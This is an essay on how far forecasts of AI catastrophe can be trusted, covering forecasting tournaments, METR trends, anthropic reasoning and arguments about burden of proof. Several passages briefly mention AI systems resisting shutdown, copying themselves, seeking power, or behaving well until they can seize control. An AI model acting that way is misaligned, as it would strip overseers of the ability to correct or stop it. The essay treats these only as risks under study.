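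Some of the eight predictions failed partly because people acted on them. Landau-Taylor notes that most wealthy countries made industry clean up in the 1970s, and that manufacturers stopped using the chemicals that damage the ozone layer. McDonough makes a similar point about Marx, whose books showed capitalists what to change to avoid a revolution. Predictions that failed because people averted the disaster are no reason to ignore the next warning.

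Schliesser (2026), in *Existential Risks in an Age of Science*, recalls that after Newton, scientists worried that the solar system might be unstable. That fear ended because their calculations, including some by Laplace, suggested that the system was more stable than they had thought. Schliesser doubts that any facts we are likely to discover will calm fears about AI in the same way.

### Why survivors find a clean record

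Unlike other disasters, human extinction could never appear in anyone's own history. In a 2010 paper, Milan Ćirković, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom called the resulting gap in the record the "anthropic shadow".

Imagine 1,000 inhabited planets, each with a 20 per cent chance per century of a disaster that kills everyone nine times out of ten. After a century, 200 planets have had the disaster and 180 of them have no survivors. If historians on the remaining 820 planets pooled their records, they would find that only 20 planets, or 2.4 per cent, had had one. If the disaster always killed everyone, their records would show no disasters at all, however high the true rate was. So the fact that no technology has ever wiped out humanity is less reassuring than it sounds.

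The philosopher Teruji Thomas, in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (2024), disputes this reasoning and argues that survival can be evidence that the risk was low. Suppose the risk per century is either 1 or 50 per cent, and we start by thinking both equally likely. The chance of surviving three centuries is 97 per cent in the first case and 12.5 per cent in the second, so after three centuries the higher figure has only an 11 per cent chance of being right. Survival can be evidence even though survivors could not have observed any other outcome. A prisoner who is still alive after a firing squad has shot at him could not have observed any other outcome either, but he has good reason to suspect that the soldiers meant to miss.

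Whoever is right, the shadow hides only disasters that leave nobody to record them. The famines that the biologist Paul Ehrlich predicted for the 1970s would have left billions of witnesses, so their absence counts fully against him. Scientists can also look for records that don't depend on our survival, such as craters on the Moon, which show how often large rocks have reached our part of the solar system. We have no similar record for AI, because we know of no other planet where anyone has built it.

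### A doubling time of 89 days, or 196

A forecaster who has no similar cases can look at the trend in AI itself. METR's best-known measure is the time horizon, the length of task that a model can complete half the time, where length is how long the task takes a skilled person. METR's January 2026 table gives a doubling time of 89 days for models released since 2024, but about 196 days for the trend since 2019. The horizon grows about 17-fold a year at the first rate and about 3.6-fold at the second.

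The two rates soon produce very different forecasts. In that table, Claude Opus 4.5 has a horizon of 320 minutes. Two years of growth at the faster rate would raise this to about 1,570 hours, or nine months of full-time work, while the slower rate would raise it to about 70 hours, or less than two weeks of full-time work.

The recent data are a better guide if something lasting changed in 2024, and a worse one if a few models happened to do well. More measurements would normally show which is true, but METR said in May 2026 that its current tasks can't reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours.

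Popper thought people often mistake trends for laws. A law describes what will happen whenever certain conditions hold, while a trend lasts only as long as its causes do. METR's trend depends partly on companies spending more every year on chips and training, so anyone who extrapolates it to 2030 is assuming that the spending will keep rising or that something else will take its place.

Popper also pointed out, in a passage that Farnam Street quotes, that watching one caterpillar carefully won't help us predict that it will turn into a butterfly. This is a problem for anyone who extrapolates from past progress, and for a sceptic who expects later systems to be as harmless as most chatbots have been.

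Even a perfect forecast of the time horizon would only help us judge whether AI will be able to do AI research, which is the first premise of the risk argument, and how long engineers have to learn to control such systems. It would not show what a system would try to do or whether people could stop it, so it could not by itself predict catastrophe. Succeeding at tasks half the time is also far from being able to carry out a complicated plan. A plan with ten stages, each with an independent 50 per cent chance of success, works about once in a thousand attempts. Many copies of a system could make many attempts, but only if the early failures didn't alert anyone.

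### From icebergs to hydrogen bombs

Jules Verne worked out in *Twenty Thousand Leagues Under the Seas* (1870) that there must be a continent at the South Pole. He said that there were far more icebergs in the south than in the north, and that icebergs come from glaciers, which form on land. Deutsch praised this argument to Walker because it explained something people had seen by something nobody had yet seen, and didn't rely on continents having been found elsewhere.

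Physicists have reasoned in the same way about a technology that did not yet exist. In 1942 Edward Teller wondered whether an atomic explosion could start a nuclear reaction that would burn up the atmosphere. Physicists had no earlier cases to count or trend to extend. Hans Bethe calculated that the air would lose energy too fast for the reaction to spread, and the first test went ahead in 1945. In a 1946 report, Teller and two colleagues reached the same conclusion but recommended further work because the argument was complex and had no satisfactory experimental foundation.

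A later test justified their caution about complex arguments. In 1954 American physicists expected a hydrogen bomb test called Castle Bravo to yield about 6 megatons, but it yielded 15. Their physics was mostly right, but they had left out a reaction because they assumed that one of the two kinds of lithium in the bomb would contribute almost nothing.

We can often test a chain of reasoning without waiting for its final step. The theory of nuclear winter, for example, requires soot from burning cities to rise into the stratosphere and stay there for years, and we can test both steps by observing smoke from other large fires. Landau-Taylor points out that smoke from burning oil wells in the 1991 Gulf War didn't rise as predicted, and that smoke from Canadian wildfires in 2017 left the stratosphere sooner than the models predicted. But Pengfei Yu and colleagues reported in *Science* in 2019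 that the wildfire smoke first climbed from 12 to 23 kilometres in two months because sunlight heated it, as the theory requires. Landau-Taylor doesn't mention this. The wildfires supported the claim that soot would rise, but weakened the claim about how long it would stay.

Researchers can test parts of the risk argument, such as whether existing models resist shutdown. They can't yet find out whether the results carry over to systems far beyond human ability, and no theory of AI predicts this with anything like the precision of nuclear physics.

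A chain of plausible steps supports a forecast to the extent that people have tested each step separately, in conditions like those of the forecast, and have looked hard for anything the chain leaves out. Plausible steps need this testing because extra details make a story more convincing but less probable. In 1982 Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked one group of professional forecasters how likely the United States and the Soviet Union were to break off diplomatic relations the next year. They asked a second group how likely it was that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two countries would break off relations. The second group gave the higher probability, although an invasion followed by a break can't be more likely than a break for any reason.

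If the paper clip maximiser thought experiment is coherent, it refutes the claim that a very intelligent system *must* be wise, because one possible exception is enough. The thought experiment doesn't show how likely such a system is.

The result of a thought experiment can also depend on an unstated assumption. Bostrom compares new technologies to beads that we draw from an urn, where a white bead is harmless and a black one destroys civilisation. If each draw has a 1 per cent chance of being black, the chance of at least one black bead in a hundred draws is 63 per cent, and it approaches certainty as we keep drawing. Deutsch objects that every white bead makes us better at surviving and so reduces the number of black ones. If the chance of a black bead starts at 1 per cent but falls by a twentieth with each white one, the total chance is 18 per cent after a hundred draws and hardly rises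 after that. We can't learn from the urn which version is right. We would have to look at whether new knowledge has made people safer from other new knowledge, and the example of vaccines suggests that it has, while that of engineered viruses suggests the opposite.

### Experts on an event that has never happened

Kahneman and the psychologist Gary Klein had long disagreed about how far to trust expert intuition, but in a joint 2009 paper they concluded that people develop reliable intuitions only if their surroundings are regular enough to learn from and they often find out whether they were right. Chess players meet both conditions, but nobody can often find out whether their predictions about human extinction were right.

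But there are experts on parts of the problem. An engineer who trains language models may know better than anyone how they respond to training, but probably knows much less about how governments behave in an emergency, or how hard it would be to disable an army. So an AI researcher's estimate of the chance of extinction combines one professional judgement with several amateur ones. Asking specialists in security, biology and government about the steps in their own fields would be more useful.

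Landau-Taylor scorns surveys that collect researchers' predictions about superhuman AI, such as those by Katja Grace, and says that even a large number of such predictions gives us no information about the event. He cites the forecasting researchers Ezra Karger, Pavel Atanasov and Philip Tetlock in support. Their 2022 paper *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* says that ordinary forecasting tournaments are badly suited to the subject, but it also proposes better methods. Averaging many guesses removes errors that differ from person to person but not errors that everyone shares.

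People also choose what to become experts on. In a 2009 survey of philosophers, about seven in ten specialists in the philosophy of religion believed in God, compared with about one in seven of all respondents. The specialists know the arguments best, but many probably took up the subject because they already believed. Similarly, people who fear an AI catastrophe are more likely than others to spend their careers studying it and less likely to stay in a job building AI.

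The atmosphere calculation suggests that experts are more useful when others can check their reasoning. Bethe had never seen an atomic explosion either, and his opinion alone would have been weak evidence. But he could show other physicists which quantities his answer depended on, and they could check them.

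## How good have forecasts of AI and of extinction been?

We can judge forecasters by their track record even when they can't show a calculation. People who predict what AI will do next year soon find out whether they were right, and several groups have published scores for these predictions. For forecasts of extinction, we can only examine how people reached them, how much they agree, and whether the same people are good at predicting other things.

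### Predictions that came due

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make forecasts more accurate, recruited 169 people for a tournament on threats to humanity. Some were experts on subjects such as AI, nuclear weapons or disease. The others were superforecasters, people who had been unusually good at predicting events over short periods. The tournament asked 172 questions, and 38 had known answers by the time the institute published *What did forecasters get right and wrong*.

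Both groups underestimated AI progress. In July 2025, AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils. The superforecasters had given this a 2.3 per cent chance and the experts 8.6 per cent. Across that question and three benchmarks, the superforecasters gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7 per cent, and the experts 24.6 per cent.

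They made the opposite mistake about green technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters had expected $4.50 and the experts $3.50. Individual forecasters also did no better than the simple rules of predicting no change or predicting that the current trend would continue. These rules had an advantage because many of the questions were about rare events or things that change slowly.

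The Forecasting Research Institute now surveys a standing panel of experts and superforecasters. In late 2025 it asked them about LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a set of difficult programming problems. According to the institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert expected the best model to solve 14 per cent of them in 2026 and 33 per cent by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 solved 33 per cent.

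The benchmark's problems change, though, and the institute warned that models might score lower on later sets. A reader pointed out that this set had only 15 problems, of which GPT-5.2 solved five. Four earlier models had solved three between them. A model that solves 14 per cent of such problems on average would solve five or more out of 15 about one time in twenty, so luck is unlikely to explain the result but can't be ruled out. *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) gives a best score of 53 per cent for the end of 2025, presumably on different problems.

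The panel also expected too little progress on METR's time horizon, measured at an 80 per cent success rate. In a survey that ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026, the median expert predicted a horizon of 3.4 hours by the end of the year. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that on 8 May METR published a figure of 3 hours and 6 minutes for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. The experts' median date for AGI in the same survey was 2050, assuming that it arrives before 2100. The survey's definition was demanding, requiring AI to outperform nine in ten professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost.

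### Errors in both directions

Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* examined the predictions of 421 people, most of them early in their careers. Half expected machines to do every job better and more cheaply than people by 2030. Three-quarters thought there was more than a 10 per cent chance that such machines would lead to something extremely bad, such as extinction.

| Prediction for the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Result |
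|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified (repairs to software) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking contests) | 62% | 82% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call technology the country's main problem | 2% | 0.6% |

These worried forecasters predicted benchmark results fairly well, but they greatly overestimated how much of the public would share their concern. They also overestimated progress on SWE-bench. That error may be due as much to flaws in the benchmark as to slower progress in AI, since OpenAI reported in February 2026 that at least 59 per cent of the 138 problems it audited had faulty tests that reject correct answers. Forecasters who expected human-level machines by 2030 scored about the same as those who expected them later, so we can't use these results to decide which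 group to believe about the 2030s.

The scenario *AI 2027* also predicted faster progress than occurred in 2025. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), the AI Futures Project compared its numerical predictions with what had happened and put overall progress at about 65 per cent of the predicted pace. It had predicted a score of 85 per cent on SWE-bench by the middle of 2025, but the best score was 74.5 per cent. OpenAI's annualised revenue slightly exceeded the prediction, at about $20 billion instead of $18 billion.

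The 65 per cent figure depends on how the team combined the scores. Seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power, so the team averaged the scores within each category first. A simple average of all 15 gives 75 per cent. Time horizons grew at 66 per cent of the pace in the team's published graph, but the graph contained a mistake, and the growth was 104 per cent of the pace the team's model implied. Todd cites a later update by the same team that puts overall progress at 70 to 90 per cent of the scenario's pace. The team's expected dates for advanced AI moved later during 2025, then slightly earlier in *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026).

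Todd thinks almost everyone has underestimated AI over the past 18 months, superforecasters and the public most of all. He thinks only the heads of AI companies were too optimistic, and only slightly. He counts himself among those who underestimated it, having predicted in August 2025 that AI would solve 97 per cent of FrontierMath in 2030. It reached 94 per cent in September 2026. But his period begins in early 2025, when, as he says, it was unclear whether a recent acceleration would last. A longer record includes more forecasts that overestimated AI. *2025 in AI predictions* includes Elon Musk's forecast that AI would probably be smarter than any single human by 2025, and rates it mostly false.

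Forecasts of the same event have been both too early and too late. In December 2024, for its latest survey, the research group AI Impacts asked more than 1,000 published AI researchers when AI would solve a famous open problem in mathematics, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems. Todd reports that their median answer was about 2054. One of the enthusiasts in *2025 in AI predictions* gave a 60 per cent chance that an OpenAI model would solve a Millennium problem in 2025. OpenAI claimed to have solved one in September 2026, but mathematicians may need several years to check the proof. If it holds, the enthusiast's forecast was about a year too early and the researchers' median was almost three decades too late.

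So a sceptic can't dismiss forecasts of rapid AI progress by saying they always turn out to be hype. This supports the first premise of the risk argument, but not the later premises about what a superhuman system would do.

### A tournament on extinction

The same 2022 tournament asked about extinction. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, it ran in four stages over four months and rewarded both accurate forecasts and explanations that made other people's forecasts more accurate. Participants also predicted one another's answers, and organisers can score those predictions without waiting for the end of the century.

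In a forecasting tournament, the median estimate of the chance that AI will cause human extinction by 2100 was 0.38 per cent among superforecasters and 3 per cent among experts, according to Longterm Wiki. Months of discussion hardly narrowed the gap. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) say in their journal article on the tournament, *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, that this would be puzzling if the participants had been weighing the evidence impartially. It is less puzzling if people look for evidence that confirms what they already think, especially when no result will ever embarrass them.

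As support, they report that the people most worried about AI made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the next few years, and that these people overestimated how worried others were about the long run. The first finding has an innocent explanation, because someone who thinks only superhuman systems are dangerous, and that they are still some way off, should make ordinary forecasts for the near future and alarming ones for later. Misjudging what other people think is harder to explain that way.

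The institute found no significant correlation between forecasters' accuracy on short-range questions and their long-range estimates. It had hoped to use that accuracy to judge whose long-range estimates to trust. The superforecasters did worse on questions about AI benchmarks, but that isn't enough reason to discard their low figure, because the two groups were about equally accurate over all 38 questions. The next large batch of answers is due in 2030.

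### Eleven sceptics and eleven worried experts

*Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes a smaller study that the institute ran in April and May 2023. The researchers brought together 22 people who disagreed strongly and asked them to find out why. The 11 sceptics were nine superforecasters and two experts. The 11 people on the worried side were all experts, but they were recruited through the effective altruism movement and staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the study, so they don't represent AI experts in general.

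The question was about existential catastrophe by 2100, which meant extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. A collapse counted if the world's population stayed below a million, or its yearly output below $1 trillion. (The world produces roughly a hundred times that now.)

The participants spent eight weeks reading, writing and arguing. The sceptics' median estimate rose from 0.10 to 0.12 per cent, and the worried group's fell from 25 to 20 per cent, which was still more than 160 times the sceptics' estimate.

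It is hard to blame this on a refusal to listen. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median worried expert 31, and each group could summarise the other's arguments well. The sceptics examined the risk argument rather than dismissing it, and still thought it very improbable that AI would destroy humanity this century. One of them remarked that even a 1 per cent risk is high from a sceptic's point of view.

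Rosenberg and colleagues asked both sides for "cruxes", questions with an answer by 2030 that would change their estimates. In their example of a strong crux, a sceptic starts with an estimate of 1 per cent and thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that the answer will be yes. A yes would raise the sceptic's estimate to 3.37 per cent, and a no would lower it to 0.41 per cent. The average of the two, weighted by their probabilities, must still be 1 per cent, because someone who expected to become more worried on average should already be more worried.

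One of the best questions they found was whether METR or a similar group would discover that an AI had dangerous abilities, such as copying itself without help and avoiding shutdown. They calculated that the answer would, on average, reduce the gap between a typical pair of participants by only 5 per cent, from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5. They point out that we shouldn't expect one question to settle a dispute this large, since people who knew of such a question would probably disagree less already.

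The two sides also wanted different evidence. The worried experts cared most about whether alignment research was working. The sceptics wanted evidence of lethal technologies, or of AI systems seeking power in harmful ways. Both sides expected to learn little from near-term economic effects and from many of the benchmarks people argue about in public.

Most of the gap came from longer-range expectations. Both groups saw about a 90 per cent chance that by 2100 AI would outperform people in more than 95 per cent of economically relevant fields. They disagreed about how soon AI would go far beyond that, how often it would acquire dangerous goals, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond. The median date for AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045 in the worried group and 2450 among the sceptics.

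The two groups almost agreed when the forecast covered a thousand years and a wider range of disasters. The sceptics gave a 30 per cent chance that AI would cause extinction, halve the population or make people very unhappy, and the worried group gave 40 per cent. Much of their disagreement about this century is therefore about how soon such a disaster would happen. The thousand-year figures are probably the least reliable in the study, and participants on both sides stressed how little anyone can know about events so far ahead.

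### Why the numbers differ so much

The event, the deadline and the people surveyed vary from one survey to another. The 2023 AI Impacts figure in the table comes from New Humanist. The 2026 figure is the estimate of the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel, as quoted in the institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026).

| Who | Event caused by AI | By | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
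| Superforecasters, 2022 | Extinction | 2100 | 0.38% |
| Experts in the tournament, 2022 | Extinction | 2100 | 3% |
| Sceptics, 2023 | Extinction or lasting collapse | 2100 | 0.12% |
| Worried experts, 2023 | Extinction or lasting collapse | 2100 | 20% |
| AI experts, 2023 | Extinction or permanent loss of power | Within 100 years | 5% |
| Expert panel, 2026 | Catastrophe | 2050 | 2% |

These differences are easy to miss in a headline. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* reports a survey run from MIT, in which 272 experts judged 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk more than 10 per cent likely to cause a catastrophe by 2030. The institute's panel put the chance of an AI-related catastrophe by then at 0.3 per cent. But the MIT survey counted any loss of more than $100 billion as a catastrophe, and Hurricane Katrina did more damage than that in 2005.

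Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, notes that we can observe smaller disasters, such as losses of a thousand lives or a billion pounds, and thinks we may learn something from them about larger ones. The institute's new Automated AI Risk Outlook uses AI models to forecast disasters of all these sizes. Harford reports that the models put the chance of AI killing about a billion people by 2050 at less than 5 per cent.

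Alexander (2026) says in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI forecasters now equal or beat the best humans on ordinary questions, but that we don't yet know how far this success extends to unusual ones. AI forecasters have no more past results on extinction to learn from than people do. Small disasters will also be a poor guide to the risk of extinction if the largest danger comes from AI systems that behave well until they can win.

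### Should anyone use the numbers?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think governments should not use probability estimates of existential risk from AI to inform policy. They first made the case in 2024 and reposted it in October 2026 as *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy*, in their newsletter AI as Normal Technology. They argue that a forecaster can justify a probability to a doubter in only three ways.

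One way to estimate the probability of extinction by AI is to count similar cases, as car insurers do, but nothing that has happened resembles it closely enough. Another is to calculate from a reliable model. In one of Conan Doyle's stories, Sherlock Holmes can put the chance of catching a thief at exactly two-thirds because he has worked out that the man is searching a known set of plaster busts for a jewel. Nobody has a comparable model of superhuman AI. That leaves personal judgement, which may be only a guess, though putting a number on it makes it look more reliable.

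Narayanan and Kapoor don't object to forecasting in general, and Narayanan advises the institute's expert panel. Their objection is partly political. If a government restricts the release of open AI models, it burdens people who may reasonably reject the forecast behind the policy. They argue that the government owes those people a justification, and that an expert's feeling that the chance is 10 per cent doesn't provide it.

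Talking Points Memo made a rougher version of the complaint in September 2026, after Evan Hubinger and others posted their estimates. It compared the exchange to late-night talk in a dormitory, where people put probabilities on things they have no framework for. But it accepted that extinction might be "a very real risk", and argued that people should think about disasters they can picture, such as a rogue AI taking over the Pacific Northwest's electrical grid.

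The usual reply is that policy assumes a probability even when nobody states one. A government that does nothing about a danger is acting as if the danger were too unlikely, or too hard to reduce, to be worth acting on. If it never says how unlikely, nobody can challenge the assumption. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves observe that governments don't worry much about alien invasions. That is surely sensible, but it rests on a judgment that the chance is tiny, not on a record of past invasions or a validated model of aliens.

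The reply shows that governments can't avoid judging how likely a danger is, but it doesn't make any particular estimate trustworthy. How much this matters depends on the policy. If a measure is worthwhile at any risk above 0.05 per cent, both groups in the 2023 study have reason to support it, whichever group is right. If it is worthwhile only above 5 per cent, governments have to choose between two estimates that eight weeks of argument didn't reconcile, and Narayanan and Kapoor's objection applies fully.

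### Two pictures of technological change

Since better arguments barely moved either group, some writers think the dispute is about something deeper. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) divides people into "transformationalists", who expect AI to change society profoundly, and sceptics, who doubt that it can or will. Each camp has a strong and a weak form. A strong transformationalist thinks the change is inevitable, while a weak one thinks it is likely if present trends continue and superintelligence is feasible.

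Fisher and Severini argue that three questions divide the camps: whether intelligence can exist outside biology, how far ahead we can sensibly predict, and what course technology follows over the long run. They argue that technical knowledge of AI doesn't settle any of them. Their history includes an early transformationalist, Henry Adams, who noticed in 1904 that coal production kept doubling. He predicted that technological progress would become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest.

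The institute's 2023 study supports part of this account. Its sceptics tended to assume that the world changes slowly. The worried experts started from the observation that the arrival of a more intelligent species, such as humans, has often wiped out less intelligent ones, including large mammals on most continents. They also put more trust in arguments with many steps. But both groups thought AI would probably outperform people at almost all cognitive work by 2100, so they can't have been divided over whether non-biological intelligence is possible.

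Sigal Samuel's Vox essay, *The AI doomers are not making an argument. They’re selling a worldview*, compares Yudkowsky and Soares's book with the view that AI is a normal technology, to which society can adapt. Samuel, who trained in philosophy, can usually weigh two arguments side by side, but she found it hard to take both of these seriously at once. She likened the dispute to the drawing that looks like a duck one moment and a rabbit the next. She concluded that each side holds a worldview whose assumptions, ways of reading evidence, methods of prediction and values support one another.

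This describes the two ends of the debate well. Yudkowsky has put the chance of doom at 99.5 per cent, and Soares told Samuel that his figure was above 95. But many people's estimates fall between theirs and the sceptics', which would be odd if everyone had to see either a duck or a rabbit. AI systems also keep producing results that may fit one story better than the other, whereas the drawing stays ambiguous. Samuel advises breaking each story into parts and examining them. *Why They Disagree*, a working paper on interviews from the Lex Fridman podcast, similarly sorts the disagreements into those about definitions, facts, causes and morals.

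People with a worldview can still change their minds. Six of the worried experts in the 2023 study lowered their estimates during the project. Three of them said they did so because politicians and the public had begun to pay attention to the risk after OpenAI released GPT-4.

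## If the evidence is weak, may the risk be set aside?

Weak evidence doesn't settle whether governments should act on the risk of an AI catastrophe. Some people put the chance at 0.12 per cent and others at 20 per cent, but the same governments have to decide for both groups. Hardly anyone who buys fire insurance expects the house to burn down, and a sceptic who thinks a disaster improbable still needs a reason for not guarding against it.

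### How much evidence to demand

The philosopher Richard Rudner argued in *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953) that how much evidence we should demand for a claim depends on how much harm a mistake would do. We should want much stronger evidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of a poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Rudner wondered how high a probability of safety the Manhattan Project's scientists had demanded before they risked an unstoppable chain reaction, and whether they had ever considered the question in those terms.

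Carl Hempel later called the chance of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis "inductive risk". Douglas (2000), in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*, applied the idea to tests of whether dioxins cause cancer in laboratory animals. Some animals get cancer without dioxin, so toxicologists must decide how large a difference between exposed and unexposed animals to count as an effect. A strict standard produces fewer false alarms but misses more real dangers, and a lax one does the opposite. Only a better experiment, such as one with more animals, can reduce both kinds of error at once.

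We can write the same trade-off for a restriction on AI. Let *C* be what the restriction costs us if AI turns out to be harmless, and let *D* be what we lose by not having it if AI turns out to be dangerous. If *p* is the probability of danger, restricting does better on average when *p* × *D* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *C*, which means when *p* is greater than

*C* / (*C* + *D*).

If the two mistakes are equally bad, the threshold is 50 per cent. If failing to restrict is 99 times worse, it falls to 1 per cent. But if the restriction would prevent only a tenth of that loss, *D* is a tenth as large and the threshold rises to about 9 per cent. The amount of evidence needed therefore depends on the policy. A rule that companies must report the results of their safety tests is a small burden and needs only modest evidence, while a worldwide ban needs far more.

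High stakes lower the threshold for acting, but they don't make the disaster more probable. Douglas says that values should influence which errors we risk but can't count as evidence for or against a hypothesis. MacGillivray (2019) wants a stricter separation, in which scientists weigh the evidence neutrally and people consider the consequences of error only when deciding what to do.

Rudner answered a similar objection, that scientists should report a probability and leave the decision to others. He argued that reporting a probability means accepting the hypothesis that the probability is correct. Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, agrees with critics that Rudner's argument is flawed, but defends his conclusion for scientists who advise governments. Douglas also points out that the public can't weigh risks that scientists took without saying so, when they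 chose a method or interpreted a doubtful result.

For extinction risk, MacGillivray's separation seems the better policy, at least as an aim. When a researcher calls AI dangerous, listeners need to know whether they think disaster is likely or only that it would be terrible.

### Who has to prove what

The burden of proof determines who loses if the evidence is inconclusive. In the United States, a company must show that a new drug is safe and effective before selling it, but the regulator must show that a dietary supplement is unsafe before taking it off the market.

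Roman Yampolskiy would treat AI like the drug. Cowen (2023), in *My Russ Roberts podcast on AI risk*, quotes a summary of his own view that puts the burden on worried people instead. It says they need a more convincing case and are too willing to reduce freedom because of a risk that is far from certain. *Inductive Risk* quotes Douglas as writing that scientists should consider the consequences of error and "set burdens of proof accordingly". On her approach, neither side carries the burden for the whole debate. A company that says its model can't help anyone make a biological weapon should have to show it, and so should a campaigner who says that only a ban will work.

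Needless restriction can also lead to deaths. An essay in Persuasion responding to a call for a treaty to ban superintelligence argues that an AI that could design a deadly virus could also design a vaccine against it. It adds that hampering AI might deprive us of tools against asteroids, climate change and famine.

Suppose that dangers other than AI carry a 0.2 per cent risk of extinction per decade and that advanced AI would halve it. A ten-year delay then adds 0.1 percentage points of risk from those dangers. To be worthwhile, the delay would have to remove most of the risk from AI for someone who puts that risk at 0.12 per cent, but only a two-hundredth of it for someone who puts it at 20 per cent.

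The vaccine example probably overstates AI's benefit a little. Moderna designed its Covid vaccine within days of seeing the virus's genetic sequence in January 2020, but trials and manufacturing took most of the year, so faster design would have saved very little time. Still, the essay is right that a restriction on AI isn't automatically the cautious choice.

### What if the argument is wrong?

A reassuring number in a safety report is only as good as the reasoning behind it. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, turned this observation into a formula:

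total risk = P(disaster if the argument is sound) × P(sound) + P(disaster if the argument is unsound) × P(unsound).

In their example, a report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion, but we think there is a one in a thousand chance that the report is seriously flawed and, if it is, a one in a thousand chance of catastrophe. The total chance of catastrophe is then just over one in a million, about a thousand times the reported figure. A one in a thousand chance of a flaw isn't an especially harsh assumption, as they cite an estimate that between 0.1 and 1 per cent of biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the best ones.

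Their main example comes from particle physics. Before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider opened in New York, physicists calculated that its chance of destroying the Earth was below two in a billion per year. The calculation took about 30 steps. If each step had a one in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the result had a 0.3 per cent chance of being flawed. After the collider had run for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom found a flaw. The physicists had overlooked that nobody could have observed the Earth's destruction. Correcting this lowered the estimate to less than one in a trillion, so a faulty safety argument doesn't always hide a danger.

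Some claims of safety are more extreme. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that the physicist Michelangelo Mangano spoke of probabilities of disaster below 10^−40 in a talk at Oxford. Nobody can be that sure of having made no mistake.

The formula works against alarming arguments too. The table applies it to one argument of each kind about AI, then changes a single input.

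| Argument | Risk if sound | Chance it is sound | Risk if unsound | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reassuring | 1 in a million | 99% | 1% | about 1 in 10,000 |
| Reassuring, with less risk if unsound | 1 in a million | 99% | 1 in 100,000 | about 1 in a million |
| Alarming | 50% | 10% | 0.1% | about 5% |
| Alarming, but less credible | 50% | 1% | 0.1% | about 0.6% |

Finding flaws in an argument for danger, as David Thorstad did with the singularity hypothesis, doesn't show that the danger is negligible. A reader who thinks such an argument is probably wrong can still put the chance of catastrophe at 5 per cent. Even being 99 per cent sure that AI is safe can leave a risk a hundred times higher than the argument for safety claims.

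These inputs are invented, though, and the totals depend almost entirely on the least certain of them. In the first row, nearly all the risk comes from multiplying two guesses, the 1 per cent chance of a flaw and the 1 per cent risk if there is one. We can therefore use the formula to see why we shouldn't trust a tiny estimate, but not to calculate a better one.

Independent arguments help more than additional guesses. The safety case for the Large Hadron Collider used three arguments. Any tiny black holes it produced should evaporate. If they didn't, they should also keep their electric charge, and cosmic rays would already have shown whether such black holes were harmful. If they lost their charge without evaporating, the survival of very dense stars showed that they would grow too slowly to matter. If three independent arguments each have a 10 per cent chance of failing, the chance that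 all three fail is one in a thousand. Reasons for thinking AI safe can combine in the same way, but not if they all assume that future systems will resemble present ones.

### Cowen's agnosticism and Alexander's starship

Tyler Cowen argued in *Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn in human history* (2023) that nobody can foresee what AI will bring, just as nobody foresaw the effects of the printing press or fossil fuels. He thinks we should respond to detailed forecasts of doom with "radical agnosticism", which treats every specific scenario as unlikely. He also distrusts long discussions of the subject, because destruction is easier to describe than a future in which many things fit together, and so people who keep arguing tend to talk themselves into pessimism.

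Scott Alexander replied in *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy* that this amounts to saying we have no idea what will happen, and therefore it will be fine. He imagined astronomers spotting an alien starship a hundred miles long on its way to Earth. We would know nothing about the aliens' intentions, and nobody would find that comforting. It would also be a mistake to list a hundred things they might do, from buying uranium to converting us to their religion, and give extinction a 1 per cent chance because it is one item on the list. The items aren't equally likely, and adding more would lower the estimate without making us any safer.

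The fallacy is real, but Cowen's essay contains a better argument, and Alexander's quotations leave most of it out. Cowen supports work on alignment and has funded some of it. He argues for going ahead because the long calm most living Americans grew up in is ending anyway, so refusing AI wouldn't keep the world as it is. He thinks we would then face great uncertainty without AI's benefits, which might include help with other existential risks, and China might take the lead. He sees no prospect of an international agreement.

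Cowen's argument compares the uncertainty of one path with that of another, as any sensible decision must. But governments can go ahead more slowly, or with more testing, and the end of a calm period in history is no argument against doing so. Cowen is also less agnostic than he claims, because he expects the good from AI to outweigh the bad considerably. Even if every specific extinction scenario is unlikely, the overall risk of extinction may not be small. A 90-year-old is likely to die within ten years, even if each particular cause of death is improbable.

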